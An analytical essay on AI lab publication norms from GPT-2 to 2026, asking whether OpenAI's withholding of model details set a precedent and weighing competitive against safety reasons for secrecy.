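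The argument from precedent did change one mind completely. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish the model. OpenAI's policy team explained the risks of misuse to him, and he still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, told him that the direct harm from GPT-2 would probably be small. What mattered, the researcher said, was that labs should learn to be cautious before they built something far more dangerous. Leahy decided at once not to publish, because he didn't want to become the famous first person to break the norm. (His model also turned out to be much worse than the original, so little depended on the decision.)

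Shevlane calls the episode a partial success, and estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could download something like the full GPT-2. The idea of staged release persisted. A large survey of the field, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), used GPT-2 as its example and recommended that outside auditors examine models between stages. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

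### GPT-3 and the move to selling access

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it kept GPT-3's on its own servers and offered customers and researchers access through an API. Shevlane studied three new ways of controlling AI research and regards the GPT-3 API as the most radical departure from normal scientific publishing of the three. The API gave OpenAI continuing control over how people used the model, as well as a source of income.

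Withholding was more effective for GPT-3 than for GPT-2 because GPT-3 was larger. Six months after the GPT-2 announcement, two students had put a comparable model online. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, identifies Meta's OPT-175B as the first successful, published attempt to replicate GPT-3. It appeared in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Cottier names the cost of computing as the main obstacle, followed by the shortage of people with the right experience.

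Other companies soon sold or offered access in the same way. Cottier writes that AI21 Labs, with Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and the Chinese company Inspur, with Yuan 1.0, emulated OpenAI's approach. Both came later and withheld weights, so they meet two of the four conditions. But similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, and AI21 had an obvious commercial reason to withhold weights. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* reported that the company planned to offer its model as a service and challenge OpenAI's dominance of that market.

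AI21 is therefore evidence both for and against a precedent. In 2019 it held back a model although it disagreed with OpenAI's reasons, which is hard to explain without a precedent. In 2021 it held back a much larger model that it wanted to sell access to, and it would probably have done so even if OpenAI had never mentioned fake news. OpenAI may still have shown AI21 that customers would pay for an API, but in that case AI21 was copying a business model that involves keeping the model secret.

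GPT-3 probably also made labs more secretive indirectly. Cottier concludes that Google and its sister lab DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something similar, but did not know how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. Both labs learned this from GPT-3 and then built their own models. If that is right, OpenAI's publication helped to start a race in which each lab had something worth hiding. Competitive pressure could then have made the labs more secretive together, without their treating OpenAI's release decision as a precedent.

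### Nine models after GPT-2

Cottier's study, dated 21 December 2022, is the best record of what developers of the largest language models disclosed in this period. It covers nine models in detail, including GPT-3 itself. In a companion post, *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier defines a "GPT-3-like" model as one trained to predict text with at least $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used. (The definition excludes models that switch on only part of their network for each piece of text.)

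Cottier found candidates by filtering a public database of AI models, then added others from conversations with experts and a list of Chinese models. Seven of the nine models met the definition. The other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, were weaker and seemed to have come from failed attempts to build a model that met it. The project took about 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022, and drew on interviews or emails with about 30 people.

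| Item | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters and details of the training method | 9 | 0 |
| Training code | 4 | 5 |
| Full training dataset | 1 (GPT-NeoX-20B) | 8 |

The first row comes from Cottier's summary. Elsewhere in the study Cottier says "almost always", so one or two of the nine disclosures may have been incomplete. Weights are hard to include in the table because their availability changed during 2022. Before OPT-175B, Cottier knew of no GPT-3-like model whose weights people outside the developer could get. Meta required researchers to apply for OPT-175B's weights, but soon anyone could download BLOOM, from an international research project, for free.

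The hyperparameters were detailed enough for other developers to use. EleutherAI, the volunteer collective behind GPT-NeoX-20B, based its settings on those in the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to search for its own. GPT-NeoX-20B was the only one of the nine models with a fully public dataset. Three years earlier, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy had accepted the argument for caution and declined to publish his GPT-2 replica.

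Nine hand-picked models are not enough to estimate a rate for the whole field. The sample is also biased towards disclosure, because it could not include models that labs kept entirely secret. Still, the difference between the first row and the other two is too large for the choice of models to explain. Companies that refused to release their code or data still published their training hyperparameters.

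### How much of this was copying

Google's record suggests that GPT-2 did not set a strong precedent. Google published T5 in 2019, withheld its chatbot in 2020, published another very large model, Switch Transformer, in 2021, and withheld two more, LaMDA and PaLM, in 2022. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason for keeping language models private. According to Turc, managers worried about generative models falling into the wrong hands. OpenAI had expressed the same fear in 2019, but Google could have come to it independently by testing its own models.

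The wider counts also suggest that GPT-2 did not persuade many labs to withhold their code. The share of notable models without published training code was flat from 2020 to 2021 and rose only in 2022, later than we would expect if GPT-2 had set a precedent. The share may have jumped in 2019, before the series begins, but the labs known to have followed OpenAI that year withheld weights.

Copying GPT-2's staged release explains the 2019 delays at AI21 Labs and Hugging Face well, but it explains later decisions to withhold data and code much less well. By 2022 most developers of the largest models were withholding data, and over half were withholding code. They had commercial and safety reasons that would have applied without GPT-2.

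The hyperparameters can be read another way, because OpenAI had published GPT-3's. A lab that copied OpenAI item by item between 2020 and 2022 would have kept its code and data private and published its hyperparameters, as most of Cottier's nine developers did. But a lab following its own interests might have done the same, since publishing hyperparameters made its results more credible to other researchers and helped it recruit them. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations only once OpenAI withheld its hyperparameters as well as its code and data.

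## Testing whether GPT-4 set a precedent, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters in 2020 and withheld GPT-4's in 2023, and several other large companies were soon withholding theirs too. GPT-2 had failed to set a precedent for withholding, and although GPT-4 probably made it easier for later labs, the sale of chatbots as products explains more of the change than GPT-4's example does. Two competitors released models without giving their size or settings before they could have read OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and Google had already told its researchers to publish less.

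### What the GPT-4 report left out

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page paper, the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The paper describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public data and data licensed from other companies, then adjusted using human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

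OpenAI had also withheld GPT-3's weights, training code and data. But the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), included most of the numbers that another lab would want.

| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers | 96 | Withheld |
| Learning rate | 0.00006 | Withheld |
| Batch size | 3.2 million tokens | Withheld |
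| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Data mix | Five datasets, with the share of each | Public and licensed data, no amounts |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld, apart from Microsoft's role as provider |
| Compute | About $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations | Withheld |

The GPT-3 paper also gave the settings for seven smaller versions. The learning rate falls from 0.0006 for the smallest to 0.00006 for the largest, while the batch size rises from 0.5 million tokens to 3.2 million. For a competitor, that series is worth more than the settings of any one model, because it shows how to adjust them as a model grows. (The description of the data was weaker. About 16% of the mix came from two collections of books that OpenAI called only Books1 and Books2.)

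By GPT-4, adjusting settings across sizes had become a large part of the work. OpenAI explained that very large training runs cost too much for extensive tuning on the model itself, so it had developed methods that behave predictably from small models to large ones. To show that they worked, it fitted a curve to small models and used it to predict GPT-4's final error:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the error at the end of training, $C$ is the compute, and $c$ is the error that would remain no matter how much compute a lab used. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. But OpenAI didn't publish the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$, and it plotted compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can therefore see that the method worked, but not how to use it or how much compute went into GPT-4.

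OpenAI did disclose a few facts about GPT-4's training data. It had filtered out some erotic text and deliberately included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics. Some questions from another test, BIG-bench, had got into the data by mistake. These facts help readers interpret GPT-4's behaviour or its test results, but they would not help anyone rebuild the dataset.

OpenAI still hadn't published the missing details by May 2024. That month, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) scored GPT-4 item by item and gave it no points for data size, data sources, compute or the amount of hardware. For at least 11 items, the scorers justified the zero by quoting the same sentence from OpenAI's report. OpenAI had said in 2023 that it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on the trade-off, but the scorers found no sign that outsiders had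 access to the data.

### The reasons OpenAI gave, and the reaction

That sentence begins "Given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and OpenAI didn't say which mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly because of competition.

Sutskever put more weight on safety in an answer to The Verge, which the blog post *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI saying* reproduces. He said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly, because AI would eventually become so powerful that releasing it made no sense. Sutskever had co-written the GPT-3 paper, so he was partly judging his own earlier work. He also expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

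That is a prediction that other labs would reach the same conclusion independently rather than by copying OpenAI. It has been about half right. In Stanford's 2025 index, five of 13 companies still released the weights of their flagship models, but only one released its training code.

Researchers mostly reacted with annoyance. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the software company Nomic AI, tweeted that OpenAI had proudly declared it was disclosing nothing about its training set, and that the word "open" no longer suited the company. Interconnects' *GPT4*, a newsletter post, called the report "a dud from a scientific perspective" and the start of an era of trade secrets. The post added that GPT-4 would be easier to reproduce now that everyone knew such a model was possible. GPT-3 had helped Google and DeepMind in a similar way, so withholding the training details hid only part of what competitors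 wanted to know.

### Flagship releases from late 2022 to 2024

The table below shows what developers published about 11 prominent models at release. "Yes" under hyperparameters means the developer published at least the learning rate and batch size.

| Date | Model | Parameter count | Hyperparameters | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | No | No | No | Private |
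| February 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) | Up to 65 billion | Yes | Named sources and their shares | For approved researchers |
| 9 March 2023 | Jurassic-2 (AI21 Labs) | No | No | No | Private |
| 14 March 2023 | Claude (Anthropic) | No | No | No | Private |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | No | No | "Public" and "licensed" | Private |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2 (Google) | No | No | Broad types | Private |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Up to 70 billion | Yes | Amount, but no named sources | Public |
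| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | No | No | Broad types | Private |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large (Mistral) | No | No | No | Private |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Up to 405 billion | Yes | Amount and broad mix | Public |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 671 billion | Yes | Amount and broad types | Public |

Some labs withheld parameter counts before GPT-4 was released. Of the four other models in the table released by 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out, three had no published parameter count. Five days before GPT-4, AI21 Labs launched Jurassic-2 in three sizes, Large, Grande and Jumbo, without saying how many parameters any of them had. Two years earlier, its technical paper on Jurassic-1 had given the figure as 178 billion.

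In research papers from 2021 and 2022, Anthropic gave the sizes of its experimental models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights. It stopped giving sizes when it had a product to sell. It launched that product, Claude, on the same day as GPT-4, so it couldn't have been following the example of the GPT-4 report. Anthropic isn't an entirely independent case, though, because its founders came from OpenAI. Several of them had worked on the GPT-3 paper, and they may have brought OpenAI's views about the risks of publishing with them.

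OpenAI could have set the precedent earlier, with ChatGPT, but few people treated that announcement as a decision about publication, since it described a chatbot adapted from an existing model and OpenAI called it a research preview. The announcement was a short blog post that outlined the training method and gave no size or settings, and AI21 and Anthropic had over three months to notice it. Competitors did notice ChatGPT's success. It had 100 million users within about two months, and in February 2023 OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a better version.

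Whether a developer kept a model's weights private is a better guide to what it published than the release date. All seven models with private weights were released without hyperparameters, both before and after GPT-4, while all four models whose weights outsiders could get had published hyperparameters. Meta and DeepSeek could have released their weights without the learning rate, but they chose to publish both.

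Most of the developers in the 2022 Rethink Priorities study kept their weights private but published their hyperparameters, as Google did for its first PaLM model in April 2022. No model in the table above has both private weights and published hyperparameters. Developers therefore seem to have changed their practice between April 2022 and March 2023, a period during which ChatGPT showed how much money a language model could make.

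These 11 models are well-known examples, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the field. The split also has exceptions outside the table. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 and described the architecture in a paper, but it didn't publish the learning rate or the data.

### Google's change of practice

Google is the most useful case for testing whether other labs copied OpenAI or withheld details for the same reasons, because it had a long record of publishing and became less open within weeks of GPT-4's release. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists the first PaLM as having 540 billion weights and 780 billion training tokens. It also lists the kinds of text used: filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, social media conversations and code in 24 programming languages.

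Google announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, eight weeks after GPT-4. TechCrunch reported that Google, "similar to OpenAI", had left out many details of how it trained the model, including the parameter count. Google described the model's size only as smaller than PaLM's, and its training data as a more multilingual mix of web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code.

TechCrunch made the comparison with OpenAI. Google gave a different reason for withholding the parameter count. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at DeepMind, told reporters that bigger models were not always better and that parameter count was not a useful way of thinking about what a model could do. His argument had some merit, because researchers knew by 2023 that a smaller model trained on more text could beat a larger one, which made size alone a worse guide to quality. But if competitors could learn so little from the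 number, Google would have lost nothing by publishing it. The argument also doesn't explain why Google left out the amount of training data, which had become more important.

Eight weeks is short enough to suggest copying, but also short enough that Google may have decided before GPT-4 came out. There is good evidence that it had at least changed its general policy on publishing research by then. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, had told staff in February, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4, to hold back research until the company had turned it into products. On 1 February, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) already described Google as trying to catch up, and five days later Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. It said that Bard would run on a "lightweight" version of an earlier model, LaMDA, but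 didn't say how large that version was.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its next flagship, is a smaller piece of evidence because it gave parameter counts for only one of the model's three sizes. It listed 1.8 and 3.25 billion for the two versions of Nano, which Google built to run on phones and other devices, but gave no counts for Ultra and Pro, which Google ran on its own servers. If Google had been following a rule, months after GPT-4, that labs no longer publish size, it would have left out Nano's figures as well.

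Google also didn't withhold exactly what OpenAI had. It named the types of chip it used for Gemini, described how it connected them in groups of 4,096, and reported that better recovery from hardware failures had raised the share of time spent on useful training from 85% to 97%. It wrote that it had followed a published method for matching the amount of training text, measured in tokens, to the size of the model, but a reader would need to know one of those numbers to work out the other.

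OpenAI, which supposedly set the precedent, later made a similar distinction. In August 2025 it published parameter counts and training time for its open-weight GPT-OSS models, but not for its flagships.

### How GPT-4 does on the four conditions

None of the cases meets all four conditions for a precedent: acting later, citing OpenAI, withholding the same items and having no separate reason to do so. Neither AI21 Labs nor Anthropic acted after GPT-4. Google released PaLM 2 later and withheld most of the same details, but it gave its own reason and had a strong commercial motive. Mistral began keeping its best models private in December 2023 and launched Mistral Large two months later as a paid service to compete with GPT-4. It withheld the same items, but selling access gave it a separate reason to do so.

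The condition about citing OpenAI deserves less weight here than it did for GPT-2. Citing OpenAI made a lab look responsible in 2019, but by 2023 it would have meant admitting to following a competitor, which few companies would want to do in public. The absence of citations is therefore weak evidence against copying. The dates and the differences between models from the same company are much better evidence.

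Meta didn't follow GPT-4's example. Five months after listing the sources of LLaMA's training data, it gave only the total amount of data for Llama 2, but it still published the learning rate and batch size. A lab copying OpenAI would have withheld those too. The threat of copyright lawsuits is a better explanation for the change, since it applies to data and not to training settings.

Still, GPT-4 may have had an effect that the test would miss. Before March 2023, companies that withheld these details usually published a product announcement instead of a paper. OpenAI published something that looked like a research paper, full of test results, but openly declined to include the method. Google's Gemini report has much the same form. The press also seemed to get used to the omissions quickly. Reporters treated GPT-4's missing details as a story in their own right, whereas TechCrunch covered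 PaLM 2's in a few sentences and moved on to what the model could do. If later labs faced less criticism because OpenAI had gone first, then GPT-4 influenced the outcome even if no lab deliberately copied it. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the labs that benefited already wanted to keep their methods private.

The big jump in models without published training code came in 2024. It could be a delayed response to GPT-4 or the result of another year of growing competition, so the counts don't settle whether GPT-4 set a precedent.

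### Newer labs and changes of course in 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, withheld information about its models even though Musk objected to OpenAI's secrecy. Musk co-founded OpenAI and, according to Fortune's 2023 article, has said that he chose its name because he wanted the lab to be transparent and publish all its research. He sued OpenAI in February 2024 over its departure from those aims. A few weeks later, xAI released the weights of its model Grok-1, but not the training data or training code. It kept the weights of its later flagship models private, and by 2025 it was one of the six companies that scored zero for information about the model itself in Stanford's index. It released the weights of Grok 2 that August, after newer models had replaced it. Because Musk had good reason to do the opposite of OpenAI, xAI's secrecy is stronger evidence of a common cause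 than secrecy at a lab that admired OpenAI would have been.

Meta had been more open, but it also began to withhold more. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 with its weights but without a technical report. That July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it open-sourced as they became more powerful. In April 2026, Meta's new superintelligence group released its first model, Muse Spark, with private weights and no published parameter count. Meta thus stopped publishing its flagship's size when it kept the weights private, as one would expect if the decision about weights drives the others. Zuckerberg's stated reason was close to the one Sutskever gave in 2023, so OpenAI's argument may have had some influence on Meta. But Meta adopted it more than two years later, after spending heavily to catch up with its competitors.

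At Google, secrecy spread from products to research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the lab had begun vetting papers more strictly to protect its lead. According to Fortune (2026), the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. These rules go further than leaving the learning rate out of a product report, because they delay ideas that other labs could use in their own models. They also continue the policy that Dean had announced two years earlier, so GPT-4 isn't needed to explain them.

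Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is more secretive than any company in the table. It announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Until then it has no flagship model to score, so every count of withholding leaves it out. The company also shows that practices can spread when people change jobs, since Sutskever had publicly defended OpenAI's policy when he was its chief scientist.

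AMI Labs is the main newcomer promising more openness. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's best-known advocate of open research, launched the Paris company in January 2026 to build world models, which learn how the physical world behaves. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes it as an alternative to increasingly closed labs, with plans to publish research. LeCun regards open source as essential to progress in AI. The promise is somewhat credible because he has staked his reputation on it and the company can use it to recruit. But OpenAI and xAI also had founders who talked about openness, and both became more secretive once they had valuable models. AMI Labs could also publish papers while withholding the data and settings of its main product.

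### Labs that became more open about their flagships

A few labs have become more open. Meta did so for a time. Its July 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 gave the learning rate, batch sizes, compute and rough data mix for a model with 405 billion weights. This was about as much detail as OpenAI had published about GPT-3, and it included more about the training data than Meta had disclosed for Llama 2. AI21 Labs kept Jurassic-2's weights private in 2023, but by 2025 its flagship model had open weights, though the lab had stopped reporting compute.

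Mistral has switched more than once between withholding and releasing its models' weights. It kept Mistral Large private in February 2024, then released the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research use that July. It kept Medium 3 private in May 2025, then published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use. A company following a settled norm would be unlikely to alternate like this. Mistral seems to decide model by model whether it gains more from selling access or from wide adoption.

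These reversals mostly concern weights and the parameter counts that come with them. Only the Llama 3.1 release clearly included hyperparameters, and Meta did not provide that level of detail for its next flagship. None of the three companies released its training data for download.

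## Weighing the reasons to withhold

Labs usually say they keep training details private because publishing them would help competitors and make AI more dangerous. Fear of copyright suits is a separate reason to hide data. Competition accounts for most of what labs withhold. Safety is a good reason to restrict weights and dangerous discoveries, but a poor reason to hide a learning rate or a parameter count.

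### What a competitor saves

A lab that publishes its hyperparameters spares its competitors some of the experiments they would need to find good ones. In a 2022 study of GPT-3-like models, Cottier estimated that published hyperparameters save a lab replicating such a model 8% of its total compute cost, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%. For GPT-3, the estimated saving was about $440,000, with an interval from $68,000 to $1.6 million.

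The 8% is an informed guess. Cottier's own starting point was that the search for hyperparameters takes 35% of the compute behind a new model. A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI lab suggested about 10%. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times as much weight:

$$\frac{3 \times 10\% + 35\%}{4} \approx 16\%$$

Cottier then halved the result, because a lab without GPT-3's settings could still have started from the published settings of similar models. The dollar figure also depends on an estimate that the compute for OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3, cost about $6 million.

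Time may matter more than money. The table gives Cottier's estimates of how much time each kind of publication saved, or would have saved, the two groups trying to match GPT-3.

| Item | Who benefits | Time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Training code | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
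| Large datasets and data-processing code | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters, so only the first row describes help that a group received. EleutherAI's volunteers, most of them part-time, worked on their code from December 2020 to February 2022, so two months would have been about a seventh of that time. Meta would have gained less because it had more engineers and they had more experience.

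Published code therefore helps weaker competitors most. The leading labs have their own code, written for their own hardware, and Cottier was 90% confident that seeing another lab's code a year or more late would speed them up by no more than a month. The exception would be code containing a large efficiency improvement that they didn't already have. So a lab worried about its closest competitors should care much more about hiding its newest methods than its older ones.

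### IBM's costs and a worked example

IBM spent $2 million on hyperparameter searches for Granite 3 8B, which was 20% of the model's total cost and close to Cottier's 16% before the halving. In a separate breakdown, IBM attributes 17% of its computing time to hyperparameter tuning. The match is weak evidence because this is one company with a fairly small model, and IBM had to divide shared costs between several models by a rule of thumb. IBM also calculated the costs from chip-hours, at $2.25 an hour, which leaves out salaries.

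IBM spent $4 million on processing data. Experiments on the data mix took 37% of its computing time, more than double the share for hyperparameters. Judging by these figures, a competitor would gain more from IBM's data recipe than from its learning rate.

Ai2, for example, published the settings for OLMo 3 Think, a model it says cost $2.75 million to train in 2025. If Cottier's 8% applies, those settings would save a lab that copied the model about $220,000, with an interval from $27,500 to $550,000. IBM's figures imply a larger saving. IBM spent $2 million on searches and $4 million on pre-training and post-training combined. At the same ratio, a search for OLMo would cost about $1.4 million, and halving that, as Cottier did, leaves about $700,000.

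So the saving is between 8% and 25% of the cost of training. For a hypothetical flagship model that cost $500 million to train, that would be $40 million to $125 million. This is probably too high, because the cost of searching grows more slowly than the cost of the final run. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and a thousand experiments of that size would add only a tenth to the cost of the final run. Competitors also have more published settings to start from than in 2022, including those from Meta, DeepSeek and Ai2. And settings that suit one architecture may not suit another.

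The estimate could also be too low. A learning rate that is too high can make training unstable, which on a large run could waste weeks of work on thousands of chips. A lab that sells access to its best model might lose far more money by releasing it a month late than it spent on the wasted compute.

If hyperparameters are worth fairly little to a competitor, it makes sense that the labs in Cottier's study published them more readily than data or code. But more labs published code than data, even though code would have saved EleutherAI more time. Copyright may explain why fewer labs published data.

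### How labs guard their lead

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers. This fits Cottier's point about new methods, because the embargo gives Google a head start in using an idea, even though it doesn't keep the idea secret for good. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the newspaper's story, researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today, which introduced the design that Google's competitors have built their businesses on.

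Some of the reported restrictions protected Google's reputation more than its methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models and work in which its own models did worse than others. Competitors couldn't have used those poor results to build anything. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reported that employees were challenging contract clauses that banned them for life from criticising the company. Google said that it didn't apply the ban to former employees and had changed the contracts for new employees. The dispute is about criticism, not training details, but a researcher who signed such a contract might be cautious about both.

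Labs also worry that competitors will train on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of this in early 2025. When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. But distillation needs only the answers a model gives through its API, so keeping the learning rate secret does nothing to stop it. Distillation may do more to make the copying lab secretive, since that lab would have a good reason not to show anyone its data.

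The newest dispute is over what outside evaluators invited into the labs may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators publish their findings freely. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab could carry its secrets to another. Proposals included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed in one lab from working at another at the same time.

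The companies' positions seem to have been changing while Reuters was reporting on them. According to Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

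The dispute matters here because the labs worried about competitors even when the readers were a few safety evaluators, bound by contract and working in the labs' own offices. Labs with that worry are unlikely to publish the same details.

### The case from safety

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs its weights or access to it. Training details help only people who can afford to train a model themselves. In 2019 that included two students with $50,000 of donated computing, so the details of GPT-2 mattered for misuse. But very few would-be criminals could use the pre-training settings of a flagship model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

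The misuse argument is stronger for post-training, which costs much less than pretraining. DeepSeek says turning its existing model into R1 cost $294,000. If a lab published a similarly cheap method for giving an open-weight model a dangerous skill, such as planning attacks on computer networks, many more people could afford to use it. That would justify withholding the data and settings for that skill, but not for the rest of the model.

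Other safety arguments are about which developers build powerful AI first, and how carefully. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early case in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because he thought they had different effects. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. He worried mainly that when developers are close to building very advanced AI, shared code and science could narrow the gap between competitors.

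A developer with a clear lead can slow down for safety and still finish first. For example, a developer nine months ahead can spend the six months it needs to make its system safe. If publication has cut that lead to two months, the developer has to choose between safety and winning, and it may expect its competitors to choose winning.

Bostrom also thought openness would reduce the chance of one group controlling advanced AI and would speed up progress, which people alive today might want even if it means more risk for later generations. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good for both groups. His argument therefore supports publishing safety work while withholding the training recipe, which is close to what OpenAI did with o3.

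The argument applies to ordinary training details only to the extent that publishing them shortens a lab's lead. Cottier's estimates suggest that a year-old codebase would make little difference among the top labs. A new training method or information about using AI to do AI research could shorten the lead a lot.

A government that steals a model's weights can run the model almost at once, while one that learns only the training code and settings still needs the chips, the data and months of training. Security is therefore a strong reason to guard weights and a weaker reason to hide code and settings, although publishing the code and settings could save a hostile state from having to steal them. Withholding them from the public isn't enough to prevent theft, because employees who know the settings can talk, change jobs or have their accounts hacked.

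When Ilya Sutskever defended withholding GPT-4's details in 2023, he put competition first, since GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a long time to build and many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became powerful enough to make causing great harm easy. But the fact that anyone who uses a powerful model can do harm with it is not a reason to hide its learning rate, which is useful only to another developer. His safety argument justifies withholding the details OpenAI left out only if it is combined with Bostrom's worry about racing, or something like it.

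In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld findings that were much more plainly dangerous. Their AI systems had helped them discover weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the US government, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

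Here the labs restricted discoveries, which an attacker might use without training a model, so the safety argument is far more direct than for withholding a parameter count. The labs also gave up some prestige by keeping impressive results private, which is hard to explain by competition alone. Their decision is good evidence that labs sometimes withhold for safety, but it isn't evidence that they withhold hyperparameters for the same reason.

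### Whether safety is a pretext

Critics suspect that labs cite safety to make commercial secrecy sound responsible. Labs' stated motives can't settle this, but a lab concerned about safety would withhold different things from one protecting its business. The table compares what each motive would lead a lab to do with what companies that keep their flagship models' weights private usually do.

| Detail | Competition | Fear of misuse | Fear of racing | Usual practice |
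|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Learning rate and batch size | Withhold | Little reason to withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Model size and compute | Withhold | Little reason to withhold | Some reason to withhold | Withhold |
| Training data | Withhold | Withhold only the dangerous parts | Withhold | Withhold |
| Scores on capability tests | Publish, to attract customers | Little reason to withhold | Withhold, or say little | Publish |
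| Results of safety tests | Publish if they help sales | Publish, without details that help attackers | Publish | Often publish |

Only competition fits all six rows. Fear of misuse gives a lab no good reason to hide a model's size or most of its training data. Fear of setting off a race explains why labs withhold their training recipes, but not why they publish capability scores. A lab that wanted to avoid encouraging competitors would keep quiet about how good its models were, since Google and DeepMind learned from GPT-3's published results that such models were worth building. Yet most labs still announce their best scores on release day.

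The labs may still be sincere. A company that worried about racing would still advertise its scores if it believed that it must sell its models to stay near the front, and that staying there lets it make AI safer. People can also have more than one sufficient reason for a decision. Outsiders can easily be too cynical. In Iulia Turc's account of Google, for example, managers seemed really worried about misuse.

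If safety were driving the secrecy, the companies with the most dangerous models should withhold the most. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave their lowest score, 14 out of 100, to both xAI and Midjourney. Midjourney's image generator can make fake pictures but would hardly help anyone build weapons. Anthropic, which talks about catastrophic risk far more than Midjourney does, scored 46. This comparison doesn't support a safety explanation, though it is only rough evidence because the scores cover much more than training details.

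Commercial motives alone don't easily explain the same scores, because IBM and Writer also sell AI to businesses and published far more than their competitors. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' disclosure mostly reflects how much they prioritize transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. That seems too strong. IBM isn't trying to sell the most capable model, so it loses less by publishing its methods, and customers in regulated industries may value the documentation. Still, competition clearly leaves companies some choice about how much to disclose.

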